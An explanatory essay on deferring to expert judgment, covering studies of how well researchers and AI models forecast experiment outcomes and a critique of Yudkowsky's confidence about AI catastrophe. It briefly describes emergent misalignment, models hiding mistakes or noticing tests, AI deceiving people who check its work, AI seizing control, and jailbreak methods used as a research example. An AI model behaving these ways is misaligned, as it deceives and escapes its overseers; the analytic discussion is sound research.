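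She should tell her colleague whether her number is her own impression or her all-things-considered view. She could say, "My own impression is 90%, but the others make me say 65%." If she says only 65%, he might ask the other four, hear 40%, and average the two figures to get 52.5%. He would then have counted the others twice, giving her own impression a quarter of the weight instead of half. If everybody in a field reports only an all-things-considered view, an outsider can't tell whether he is hearing many judgments or one judgment many times. *Tools for deferring gracefully* calls it respectable to defer and say so, and least respectable to defer while pretending not to.

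The two may be hard to keep apart. *Here are choice parts of my model of deference* expresses doubt that people can do it for long. An impression the researcher wrote down before talking to anyone is safer than one she tries to reconstruct after a year of arguing with the other four.

### Working on an idea without believing it

The colleague can act on the accusation while still thinking it is probably false. If the result is wrong, he will waste a year. He could first spend four weeks repeating the original experiment. If the chance that the result is wrong is 5%, the check would save him an average of 2.6 weeks, which is less than the four weeks it takes. At 17%, it would save about nine weeks. So the researcher's unexplained verdict should change what he does this month, even though he still thinks there is an 83% chance that she is mistaken.

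Whether to pursue an idea depends on how likely it is to be true, how valuable it would be if true, and how much work it would take to test. A mathematician in 2025 could have been 95% sure that Erdős's unit distance conjecture was true and still reasonably have spent a year looking for a counterexample.

When the researcher combines her own opinion with other people's to make such a choice, she should average the expected values rather than average the chances and the values separately. Suppose she thinks an idea has an 80% chance of working and would then be worth 10 units, while the others give it a 20% chance and a value of 2. If she gives both sides equal weight and averages the chances and the values separately, she gets 50% of 6, or 3. But the high chance and the high value belong to the same view, and averaging the two expected values, 8 and 0.4, keeps them together and gives 4.2.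 An idea that costs 4 units to try would be worth trying on the second calculation but not on the first.

In 1990, the philosopher Philip Kitcher also made a version of the argument that a field does better if some of its members go against the consensus. For example, ten researchers might have one problem and two methods, only one of which can work. They all agree that method A has a 70% chance of being the right one and method B has a 30% chance. Each person who uses the right method has a 50% chance of solving the problem.

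| Researchers on method A | Researchers on method B | Chance that somebody solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 70% |
| 9 | 1 | 85% |
| 8 | 2 | 92% |
| 6 | 4 | 97% |

If all ten used the method they thought more likely to work, they would fail 30% of the time. If four of them used method B instead, they would fail only 3% of the time. This is a good reason for a field to tolerate people with unusual hunches, including ones they can't explain.

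All ten researchers in the example can agree that method B has a 30% chance, and four of them can still work on it. The table shows that they should do different work even if they share every belief, so it doesn't give those four a reason to be more confident in method B.

Defenders of stubborn researchers may answer that real people don't spend years on something they think will probably fail. Someone who believes in method B will work harder on it and may notice possibilities that a half-hearted colleague would miss. If so, a field may be better off with a few overconfident members. But their confidence is then weaker evidence that method B works, since they would need it to keep going either way.

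Selection further inflates the estimates an outsider hears. Suppose ten researchers privately put method B's chance of success at between 10% and 60%, and four choose to work on it. Those four will mostly be the ones who rate it highest, so an outsider who asks only them will hear something like 50%, though they may all be sincere. He would learn more by asking all ten, or by finding out what the four thought of the method before they chose it.

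## How well AI researchers predict experiments

Machine-learning researchers often credit a colleague with good *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. This skill looks learnable in their field, because an experiment may take only a few days and usually produces a numerical result. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether researchers or AI models have it.

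### Which of two ideas will work better?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers to read descriptions of two methods with the same purpose, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and predict which would do better on a set of standard tests. The pairs came from conference papers that had already compared the two methods, so the answers were known. All the researchers worked on language models or read widely about them, and about two thirds had published on their assigned topic. Five researchers judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

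The majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about what tossing a coin would get. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up earlier papers. It was right on 29 of the 45, or 64.4%.

The best researcher on each topic did better, and together these five scored 60.0%. But Wen and colleagues picked them by their results on the same 45 pairs, about nine per topic. If five people tossed coins on nine questions, the best of them would get about 69% right on average, so the 60.0% is no evidence that any of the researchers had skill. The researchers also agreed with the majority vote 75.1% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a shared expert opinion than it sounds, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority, and five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

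With only 45 pairs, the true accuracy of the majority vote could plausibly be between 35% and 63%, and 63% would show useful skill. The model's seven-pair lead could also be luck. We can be much surer that the model has some skill, because it was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs. The 45 pairs were apparently harder than most, since the model did worse on them than on the full set.

The researchers also had only short standardized summaries to work from, and someone who has spent months on a problem may know things that no summary contains. Still, if experts had a strong sense of which method would win, a vote of five of them should have shown some sign of it. Mathematical complexity often misled the researchers into choosing the more complicated idea when it was the worse one. An outsider could correct for that bias without knowing anything about the methods.

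### Ratings before and after 100 hours of work

Reviewers of research plans usually give a rating instead of predicting a winner. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested what such ratings are worth by having the plans carried out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, written either by a human expert or by an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Other reviewers had already scored the bare ideas in an earlier study, on the same scale from 1 to 10:

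| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas started ahead on every measure but finished behind on all of them. The final differences are small enough to be chance, but the fall in the AI ideas' scores is too large to be chance.

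The reviewers seem to have been roughly right about the human ideas as a group, since most of the average scores hardly changed. But they couldn't tell which ideas would turn out well, because in most cases an idea's score before the work correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. The AI ideas that had seemed more exciting beforehand tended to end up less exciting.

The written reviews help explain this. When reviewers had only the plan, they often assumed that the method would succeed and asked how interesting that would be. One of them admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". After the work was done, they looked at the results and also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that nobody had mentioned before. In six of the AI projects, the researchers had used a cheaper automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human judges, but excluding those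 six didn't change the result.

All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. The second set of reviewers judged finished papers, including how well somebody else had carried out each idea, so a weak correlation could partly reflect differences in execution. But a funder who ranks proposals faces the same problem, because the funder is also paying for whatever the team produces.

### How TasteVal measures the choice of experiments

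A researcher who can't predict the result of an experiment may still be good at choosing which one to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this second skill in 24 human experts and 20 AI models on eight tasks, such as choosing data to train a small language model. Participants only decided what to try and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent, the same for all of them, wrote the code and ran the experiments, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

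The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. Suppose the expert uses all 40 hours and ends with a certain score, while the model reaches that score after 20 hours. Then the model's multiplier is

40 / 20 = 2

because it needed half as much computing to get as far. If the model finishes with the lower score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead, and the multiplier falls below 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
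|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 |
| Best human attempt on each task | 1.00 | |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 |

The intervals are wide because a model could be many times better than the experts on one task and many times worse on another. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval is above 1. Its lead over a typical expert is probably larger than 2.3, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the average of its runs with the best of about three human attempts per task.

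TasteVal uses tasks chosen to give quick and reliable feedback. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes and contained little random noise, which is about as kind a learning environment as research offers. TasteVal also tested models on four of the tasks with the scores and scoring method hidden, and the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried the harder version, so we don't know how much worse they would have done. TasteVal also gives everyone the problem to work on, so it doesn't test the part of research taste that involves choosing a problem worth solving.

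The best human researchers began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The models mostly did not do this, and Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments, given the earlier results from the same attempt. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation in training would allow. There were no human predictions to compare these with.

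### Whether a test scores outcomes or preferences

Two other tests from late 2026 are also presented as measures of research taste, but they score different things. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models each read seven recent papers and proposed small follow-up experiments. Before the experiments ran, each model ranked its proposals and estimated the probability that each would pass a threshold the model had set. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last. This is unusual because researchers normally don't find out what rejected ideas would have shown.

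The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192 against real outcomes, better than the 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often such experiments passed. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had seen only the paper and the short descriptions of the experiments, did about as well. The searching and planning that went into a proposal apparently did not measurably improve the model's ability to predict whether the proposal would pass.

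The models' rankings were scored against the opinions of three AI auditors, who judged how valuable each result was. A model's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, Kanke found no clear advantage over taking the experiment the model had written down first. No human researchers took part, so the test doesn't show whether people would rank their own ideas better.

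A high pass rate isn't a sign of good taste, because the researcher may be setting easy tests. Four of the proposals for one paper tested the same idea, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three passed because they required a difference of 5 percentage points, and the fourth failed because it required 8.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only about 18% as well as those papers matched one another. This shows that the models don't choose ideas as the field does, but the field may be following a fashion. An unusual proposal would score badly even if it led to a breakthrough.

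Zhong and colleagues tried to deal with this by asking experts to review proposals without knowing who had written them. The experts thought the AI proposals were weakest in their chance of success, and that those unlike any human paper were the worst. But nobody carried out the proposals, and Si and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely heavily on such ratings.

### Surprises in alignment research

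In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result about AI alignment that few people seem to have expected. They trained a language model to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then began to give malicious advice and to say that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Owain Evans, who led the group, said that they had earlier shown researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real ones highly surprising.

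A rating of surprise is harder to score than a probability. We also can't estimate how often alignment researchers are wrong from one famous surprising result, just as we couldn't estimate this for mathematicians from the disproved conjectures. We would need forecasts for many training experiments, including those in which nothing went wrong.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, collected more than 5,000 cases in which the task is to predict whether training a certain model on a certain dataset will noticeably increase one kind of bad behaviour, such as flattering or deceiving users. They measured the behaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in open conversation.

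One study compared AI forecasters with simple statistical methods at predicting whether training would increase a bad behaviour in an AI model, but it included no human researchers. One measure was how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case in which the behaviour increased than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.50. Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast, while a formula that combined four numbers scored 0.80. For two of the numbers, an AI model read the training data and rated how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour. The other two were how often the behaviour had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model being trained showed it beforehand.

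When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers and let it use its own judgment, it separated the cases almost as well as the formula, scoring 0.785. But its probabilities were badly calibrated. Its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the formula's 0.134 and worse than the 0.17 from predicting 22% every time, which is about how often the behaviour increased. As with Goldberg's clinical psychologists, a formula combined the evidence better than the expert did.

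The formula also shows that this kind of prediction can be learned. An effect that surprised specialists in 2025 was partly predictable by 2026, after someone had run enough experiments and recorded all the results.

### Do alignment researchers agree with each other?

Many judgments in alignment research are about which projects are worth doing, and no experiment settles that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how much ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience agreed on such questions. The researchers rated research proposals written by an AI model, discussed them in pairs and then revised their ratings.

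At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability *a*, independently of the others. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.53

which gives *a* ≈ 0.62. If they also share some mistakes, they must be right less often than that. So without knowing which proposals were better, we can say that the researchers' first impressions were probably right no more than about 62% of the time.

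Discussion didn't generally improve agreement between researchers. When Baig and colleagues compared revised ratings from researchers who had discussed the same proposals separately, agreement was 49%. It was 68% when a researcher said after the discussion that she was strongly confident. A strong opinion still held after discussion with a colleague may therefore deserve more weight than a first reaction, though this rests on only 65 comparisons. For the final set of test questions, Baig and colleagues kept only strong opinions about proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart out of five. They estimate that other researchers agree with these opinions 77% of the time, while the best AI model agreed 60% of the time.

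The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. An outsider who hears two alignment researchers disagree should ask about all three causes. An experiment might settle a disagreement about facts, and rereading the proposal would clear up a misreading. But a disagreement about weights is partly about what matters, and no track record would show who is right about that.

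Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that these researchers were right, because TASTE measures their preferences and not how the projects turned out.

### From next week's experiment to much more capable systems

The tests provide little evidence that AI researchers have a strong general intuition for what will work, but they don't rule out that some do. A researcher who has trained the same kind of model for five years might predict the results of her own experiments far better than the 25 researchers predicted those of other people's. A colleague can check by asking her to write down predictions for her next 20 experiments.

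Suppose a researcher predicts which of two equally likely results an experiment will have, and she is right 65% of the time. Her prediction then multiplies the odds of the result she picks by 65/35, or about 1.9. That helps someone choosing among a hundred cheap experiments, but it isn't much of a reason to abandon a year's work.

Her record of predicting experiments is an even weaker reason to believe her about systems far more capable than people. She learns next week whether her experiment worked, but nobody has yet seen how such a system behaves, so she has had no feedback on that question. Alignment researchers disagree about how much they can learn about it from today's systems. Suppose her colleague assumes, with no way to check, that there is an even chance her skill carries over and that otherwise she is only guessing. He should then expect her to be right 57.5% of the time, so her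 judgment that a claim is true should multiply his odds on it by about 1.35.

There is a little evidence that some skill can carry over. Chen and colleagues fitted their formula to results from 12 weaker models, and it still scored 0.80 when they tested it on five stronger models and new datasets. But even the strongest of those five were ordinary models that researchers could train and examine as often as they liked. A much more capable system might notice that it was being tested, a problem that would not have come up when fitting a formula to weaker models.

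The part of a long-range claim that applies to existing systems can be tested now. If a researcher believes a training method will fail on very capable systems because models learn to hide their mistakes, she can predict how often the next generation of models will hide theirs. If she is right, we learn that she understands that mechanism, but we still have to judge separately whether it will matter as much later.

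### When the better forecaster is a model

In some of these tests, a model did better than the experts, so an outsider may soon have to decide whether to defer to a model, which may be no better than the experts at explaining its predictions. Wen and colleagues call their own system a black box. So far, models that give no reasons have been more accurate than models trained on written reasoning. Wen and colleagues' system was right 77% of the time when they trained it only on which idea had won, but 48% of the time when they trained it on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to correct answers. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with another model, which scored 0.68 after training on outcomes and 0.54 after training on reasoning. The gap may just reflect poor reasoning, since models that could barely do the task had written it.

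The checks that apply to a human expert also apply to Wen and colleagues' model. It had 6,000 past comparisons to learn from, so it could have acquired the skill for methods like those in published papers, and its record on those is good. On 33 comparisons from the unpublished projects that Si and colleagues had paid researchers to carry out, it was right 63.6% of the time, but with so few cases this could be luck.

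Wen and colleagues also tested whether the forecaster relies on a simple rule. They used another model to suggest features of ideas that might sway the forecaster, such as being more specialized, and kept 289. On average, the forecaster was right 81% of the time when the feature favoured the winning idea and 69% of the time when it didn't. So the forecaster relies somewhat on such features but must also use something else. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference.

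These tests are much easier to run on a model than on a person. No human expert could judge 1,585 pairs, then judge them again with one detail changed, without remembering the first answers. Baig and colleagues found that just swapping the order of two proposals could move a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

Independent second opinions are harder to get from models. Kanke found that models from the same company ranked experiments more similarly than models from different companies did. If the researcher's colleague asks ten copies of one model about his plan and they all predict failure, he should treat their agreement as weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts, much as he would if ten of the researcher's former students agreed.

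## Alignment researchers who are more confident than their written arguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent more than twenty years warning that AI could destroy humanity, and he is now almost certain that it will. He co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom probably did more than anyone else to make people take the danger seriously. Many alignment researchers share his worry but not his confidence. Several have pressed him in public for his reasons, and he has answered at length, so an outsider can apply the checks to him in unusual detail.

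### What Yudkowsky claims

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of more than 40 reasons for his view. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can.

He thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with the simple ideas that work. He would settle for an AGI that did one decisive and useful job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks researchers can't achieve even that with the methods they have.

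His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI will not stop at human ability, and a system far more intelligent than people could find a way to kill them all.
2. Developers train AI by rewarding its outward behaviour, which does not let them choose what it ends up wanting. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, and humans went on to invent contraception.
3. Developers have to do this training while the system is too weak to be dangerous, and then rely on its good behaviour continuing once it is strong. A system with other aims might behave well only until it could win.
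4. If the good behaviour stops at that point, everyone dies, and nobody can correct the mistake. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try".
5. Careful developers can't solve the problem by holding back, because others will be able to build a dangerous system within a couple of years.

A reader could accept all five steps without being nearly certain of extinction. The third step, for instance, is a reason to think good behaviour might not last, but not a reason to think it would fail 99% of the time rather than 30%.

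### His case for trusting his own judgment

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky argues against advice he often hears, that someone who disagrees with most experts should move towards their view. He calls this "modest epistemology" and objects that following it means ignoring what you know about yourself. He thinks someone who has studied and practised probabilistic reasoning should take that into account when judging their own reliability. Under the modest rule, they could consider only that they belong to the large group of people who think they reason well. By the same rule, Yudkowsky says, the first superintelligent machine should conclude that it is a psychiatric patient, since everyone so far who believed they were vastly more intelligent than other humans was wrong.

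He admits that a crank could use the same defence. He answers that people can misuse any rule of reasoning, so there is no point in designing one to restrain cranks.

Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning time or money they can't get back. She wanted to improvise a class and see what happened, and she still disagreed with him after hearing and understanding his reasons. He judged that he was more likely to be right and spent about two months on a careful script, which failed. He has since been slower to disagree with her, especially once she has heard him out.

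Yudkowsky's general argument seems right, but it is advice for the person who holds the belief. He can examine his own reasoning, but an outsider who can't follow it knows only that he finds it sound. The outsider needs some evidence that a crank couldn't also supply.

The book's best-known example of beating the experts is also disputed. Yudkowsky sided with economics bloggers who said the Bank of Japan should print more money, and he wrote that its refusal had cost the country trillions of dollars. A later critic agreed about the policy but argued that Yudkowsky had greatly exaggerated the cost.

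### Can researchers learn about alignment from experiments?

Paul Christiano, who led an alignment team at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, replied to *AGI Ruin* two weeks later with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He begins with 19 points of agreement, including that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humans, and that this could happen abruptly. In a comment on the post, he put the chance of losing control this way at closer to 20% than 99.99%.

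Much of the difference between Yudkowsky and Christiano comes from how much they think researchers can learn in advance. Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he says that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the much stronger claim that researchers can't learn anything useful from earlier failures. Christiano expects them to learn a great deal from weaker systems. Researchers can already build small models that show a problem such as deception and test ways of detecting it. He worries more that companies will skip this work, because they can sell valuable products without it.

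Yudkowsky accepts in *AGI Ruin* that people can learn from weaker systems and even provoke some problems early. But he says this will save them only if they foresee all the deadly problems, reproduce them in weak systems, and find solutions that still work in strong ones. He has since added that he doesn't expect theory to solve alignment either. He wants humanity to stop and find ways to make people more intelligent first.

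Suppose survival depends only on those three steps, and each has the same chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. A 21% chance at each step gives about a 1% chance of survival, since 0.21³ is about 0.01, while a 93% chance at each step gives about 80%. Nobody has measured the chance at each step, and a person could believe either figure without making an obvious mistake.

Both men argue for their figures by analogy. Yudkowsky compares training to evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Evolution did not make humans want what it selected for. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks that people who carefully bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction would probably succeed across the present range of human behaviour, and fail only far beyond it.

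Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much AI can help with alignment research. Christiano says that in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one, so people could use an AI's ideas about alignment without trusting the AI. Yudkowsky answers that people can't foresee the consequences of a plan from something much more intelligent than they are. Ordinary research provides plenty of support for Christiano's claim, but human researchers rarely try to deceive the people checking their solutions.

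Nobody has yet built such a system, so neither of them could have learned the answer through practice with quick feedback. An outsider therefore has to ask where Yudkowsky's extra confidence comes from.

### Can a correct intuition outrun its explanation?

Christiano thinks that Yudkowsky raises many good points but makes "confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument." Yudkowsky partly agrees that his confidence doesn't come from his arguments. In 2021 he debated AI risk in writing over several days with Richard Ngo, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. Yudkowsky told Ngo that much of his own knowledge came from using a few deep generalizations and seeing them hold in new cases. He said that trying to convey the real source of his knowledge "feels doomed" because most of his audience had no such experience. He thought Ngo would need homework exercises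 to understand what he meant by utility (roughly, how much a mind values each outcome), but he didn't know how to set them.

This is a claim to tacit knowledge, and Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky offered some predictions that were already common knowledge, such as that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops them making money one way, they look for another. Ngo objected that people easily overestimate how well a theory fits facts they already have. Yudkowsky thought people make the same unfair demand of evolutionary psychology, whose best evidence is too familiar to impress anyone. He added that superforecasters predict politics well without stating any theory. But we trust superforecasters because their predictions have been scored, which supports Ngo's request for successful predictions.

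Yudkowsky said he was less sure about AI than he would be about physics. He would tell someone that a perpetual motion machine can't work, but with AI he watches for a "miracle", meaning a hopeful development that his model doesn't expect. When Ngo asked how likely a miracle was to save humanity, Yudkowsky would say only that the chance was below 10%.

Yudkowsky may also be withholding some of his reasons. In another part of these debates, with Ngo and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, he said that publishing a true theory of what makes AI more capable would harm the world, while a false theory couldn't support his argument. His worry about publishing is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether he has such a theory. He could still use one to make forecasts without revealing it.

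The subject came up again in the comments on Christiano's post, where Ngo wrote that if Yudkowsky understood his ideas well enough to justify his confidence, he would have found them easier to explain. Zack M. Davis, a regular writer on the forum, asked why Ngo was so sure that experts can't have correct intuitions beyond what they can explain. Davis agreed that listeners may want an explanation before they believe an expert, but said the expert's own confidence should depend on whether she is right, not on how easily she can convince people.

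Ngo replied that this was a judgment call, and gave three things that influenced his:

- An expert should find it much easier to explain an idea to other experts than to the public.
- Explaining an idea to other experts should be much easier than persuading them that it is true.
- An intuition is much more likely to be correct if the person has a clear sense of what evidence would strengthen it.

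Ngo thought Yudkowsky did poorly on all three, and that the last was the most important. When Ngo asked for predictions made in advance, Yudkowsky seemed confused that Ngo cared about them, and Ngo came away thinking the intuitions were less solid than Yudkowsky believed.

On the second criterion, Ngo seems a little harsh. Christiano can restate many of Yudkowsky's arguments and accepts a good number of them, so Yudkowsky has explained a lot to his peers. But he hasn't managed to explain why the probability should be so close to 100%.

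Christiano then agreed with Davis that an intuition can justify high confidence without a clear explanation, but he thought it should still rest on something that other people can check. Yudkowsky might have trained his intuition by predicting events, in which case he should be able to show this with public forecasts within a few years. Or he might have tested it against kinds of reasoning that everyone already trusts, as mathematicians do when they develop good hunches about theorems from years of proving similar ones. He then wouldn't need to write down a convincing argument, but he should turn out to be right unusually often when people work through a disputed point in detail. Two mathematicians with opposite hunches about a theorem similarly settle it by looking for a proof.

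Christiano offered to make forecasts against Yudkowsky on any questions that Yudkowsky thought would show the value of his intuitions.

### Garfinkel's list of past mistakes

Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI looked at the forecasts Yudkowsky had already made. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he warned people against giving Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other capable people who have studied the subject for a long time. These are his main examples:

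| When | What Yudkowsky believed | What Garfinkel says about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default lead to human extinction | Wrong |
| 2001 | His institute's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power would probably build an AI that improved itself and abruptly transformed the world | Looks wrong, since progress has needed huge amounts of computing and data |
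| Early 2010s | The arguments for AI risk justified a chance of doom of around 50% | The arguments still had large gaps |
| Mid-2010s | Theorems about consistent choice say a lot about how advanced AI will behave | Later critics found that they say little |

Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never seemed to take this record into account in public. Christiano adds in his post that Yudkowsky predicted physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, which they then found in 2012.

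Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Critics still thought the post was unfair. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared the first two examples to digging up someone's high-school essays. Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time and has since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. He had also called the AI date "only a guess". Habryka thought Yudkowsky was largely right about the other three, so they weren't mistakes he had failed to admit.

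Ngo objected that the list ignored what Yudkowsky had got right. Yudkowsky saw very early that AI would matter enormously and could be dangerous, and many people who once dismissed the idea have moved towards his view. People who never make bold claims give critics no embarrassing predictions to cite, and Ngo called a mixed record "the price of entry" for doing original work.

Garfinkel replied that original thinkers don't necessarily give accurate probabilities. Someone may be the first to take an idea seriously because he was more willing than others to go beyond the evidence. This seems the right distinction to use when deciding how far to defer. Yudkowsky's early insight is a good reason to read his arguments, but weaker evidence that the risk is 99% rather than 20%.

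Garfinkel later published some corrections. He acknowledged that he had not explained how to weigh Yudkowsky's mistakes against his successes, so the post didn't properly support its advice about deference. He also said he should have explained how he chose the examples. He had read many old documents, come away with a bad impression of Yudkowsky's record, and used the cases that first came to mind. He said he would now add caveats to the example about consistent choice or drop it. But he still saw a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and he thought the nanotechnology case was important because it closely resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI.

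A list like this gives us some evidence of how often Yudkowsky raises false alarms, though we can't calculate a success rate from it. The rate of false alarms largely determines how much weight an alarm deserves. Suppose that his arguments alone bring a reader to a 50% chance of catastrophe, and that he would be nearly certain of catastrophe in 90% of the worlds where one is coming. If he would be just as certain in only 10% of the safe worlds, his certainty should raise the reader's estimate to 90%. If he would be that certain in 60% of the safe worlds, it should raise the estimate only to 60%. The nanotechnology scare is a reason to lean towards the second figure, though his age at the time weakens that reason.

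Yudkowsky has admitted one mistake that is relevant to his present argument. In 2008 he argued with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would advance rapidly by improving itself. He told Ngo in 2021 that he had overlooked the more boring possibility that people would get powerful AI by training it with far more computing power. He still thought his argument about self-improvement was correct, but something else had happened first. Ngo answered that the argument was wrong because it relied on an unstated assumption that nothing else would make it less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted the point and said that he had learned to state such assumptions explicitly, and that he could be wrong about other things in a similar way.

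Admitting the mistake counts in his favour, since many people never do. But he had defended the argument for years without noticing a gap in it, and his argument about extinction could have one too.

He made a worse forecast later in the same debate, when he said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars became commercial. In a note added afterwards, he called the wording incautious and downgraded the forecast to a tentative guess. Waymo now sells rides in driverless cars in several American cities. His forecast was a passing remark, so it shouldn't count for much, but it errs in the same direction as the nanotechnology forecast.

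### One bit from the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano did compare forecasts on one question, whether an AI would win a gold medal between 2022 and 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded.

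The likelihood ratio between the two forecasters is

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

A factor of 2 is one bit of evidence, so Christiano had agreed in advance that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if an AI won gold. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is about an eighth of a bit.

Someone who trusted the two men's forecasts equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by 2 to 1, and someone who favoured Christiano's by 10 to 1 should still favour Christiano's by 5 to 1. For the second person to favour Yudkowsky's by 10 to 1, Yudkowsky would have to win about seven independent bets of this size.

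Other people made forecasts on much the same question in 2022, though the exact terms differed:

| Forecaster | Chance of a gold medal |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2.3% |
| Christiano | 8% |
| Domain experts in the same tournament | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | 16% |
| A reader who commented on Christiano's post | 30% |
| A public prediction market, after another reader had bet it down from 58% | 40% |

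Yudkowsky did about seven times better than the superforecasters. But the market did 2.5 times better than he did, and nobody would take that as a reason to trust its traders over him about human extinction.

The bet is weak evidence about extinction because neither man had derived his forecast from his larger theory. Christiano described the bet as a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and Yudkowsky had spent even less time on his forecast. Both expected similar methods to succeed. There was almost no past trend to extend, and companies had invested little in proving theorems, so the result couldn't show whether progress is smooth in areas where they invest heavily.

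Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt leap in what AI can do, from 30% to 50%. That multiplies the odds by about 2.3, so by his own reckoning the result was modest evidence for part of Yudkowsky's view.

The contest was also less informative than it might have been. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of that year's problems were easy or medium by Olympiad standards, and no harder than ones AI could already solve. The sixth was exceptionally hard, and no AI system solved it. Christiano had given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years, but Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that, so their forecasts couldn't be compared on that question.

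Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for better bets. Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, and found no clear disagreement that they could settle "before the end of days". Yudkowsky's theory rules out very little before the catastrophe it predicts. It could still be true, but it gives him few chances to earn trust.

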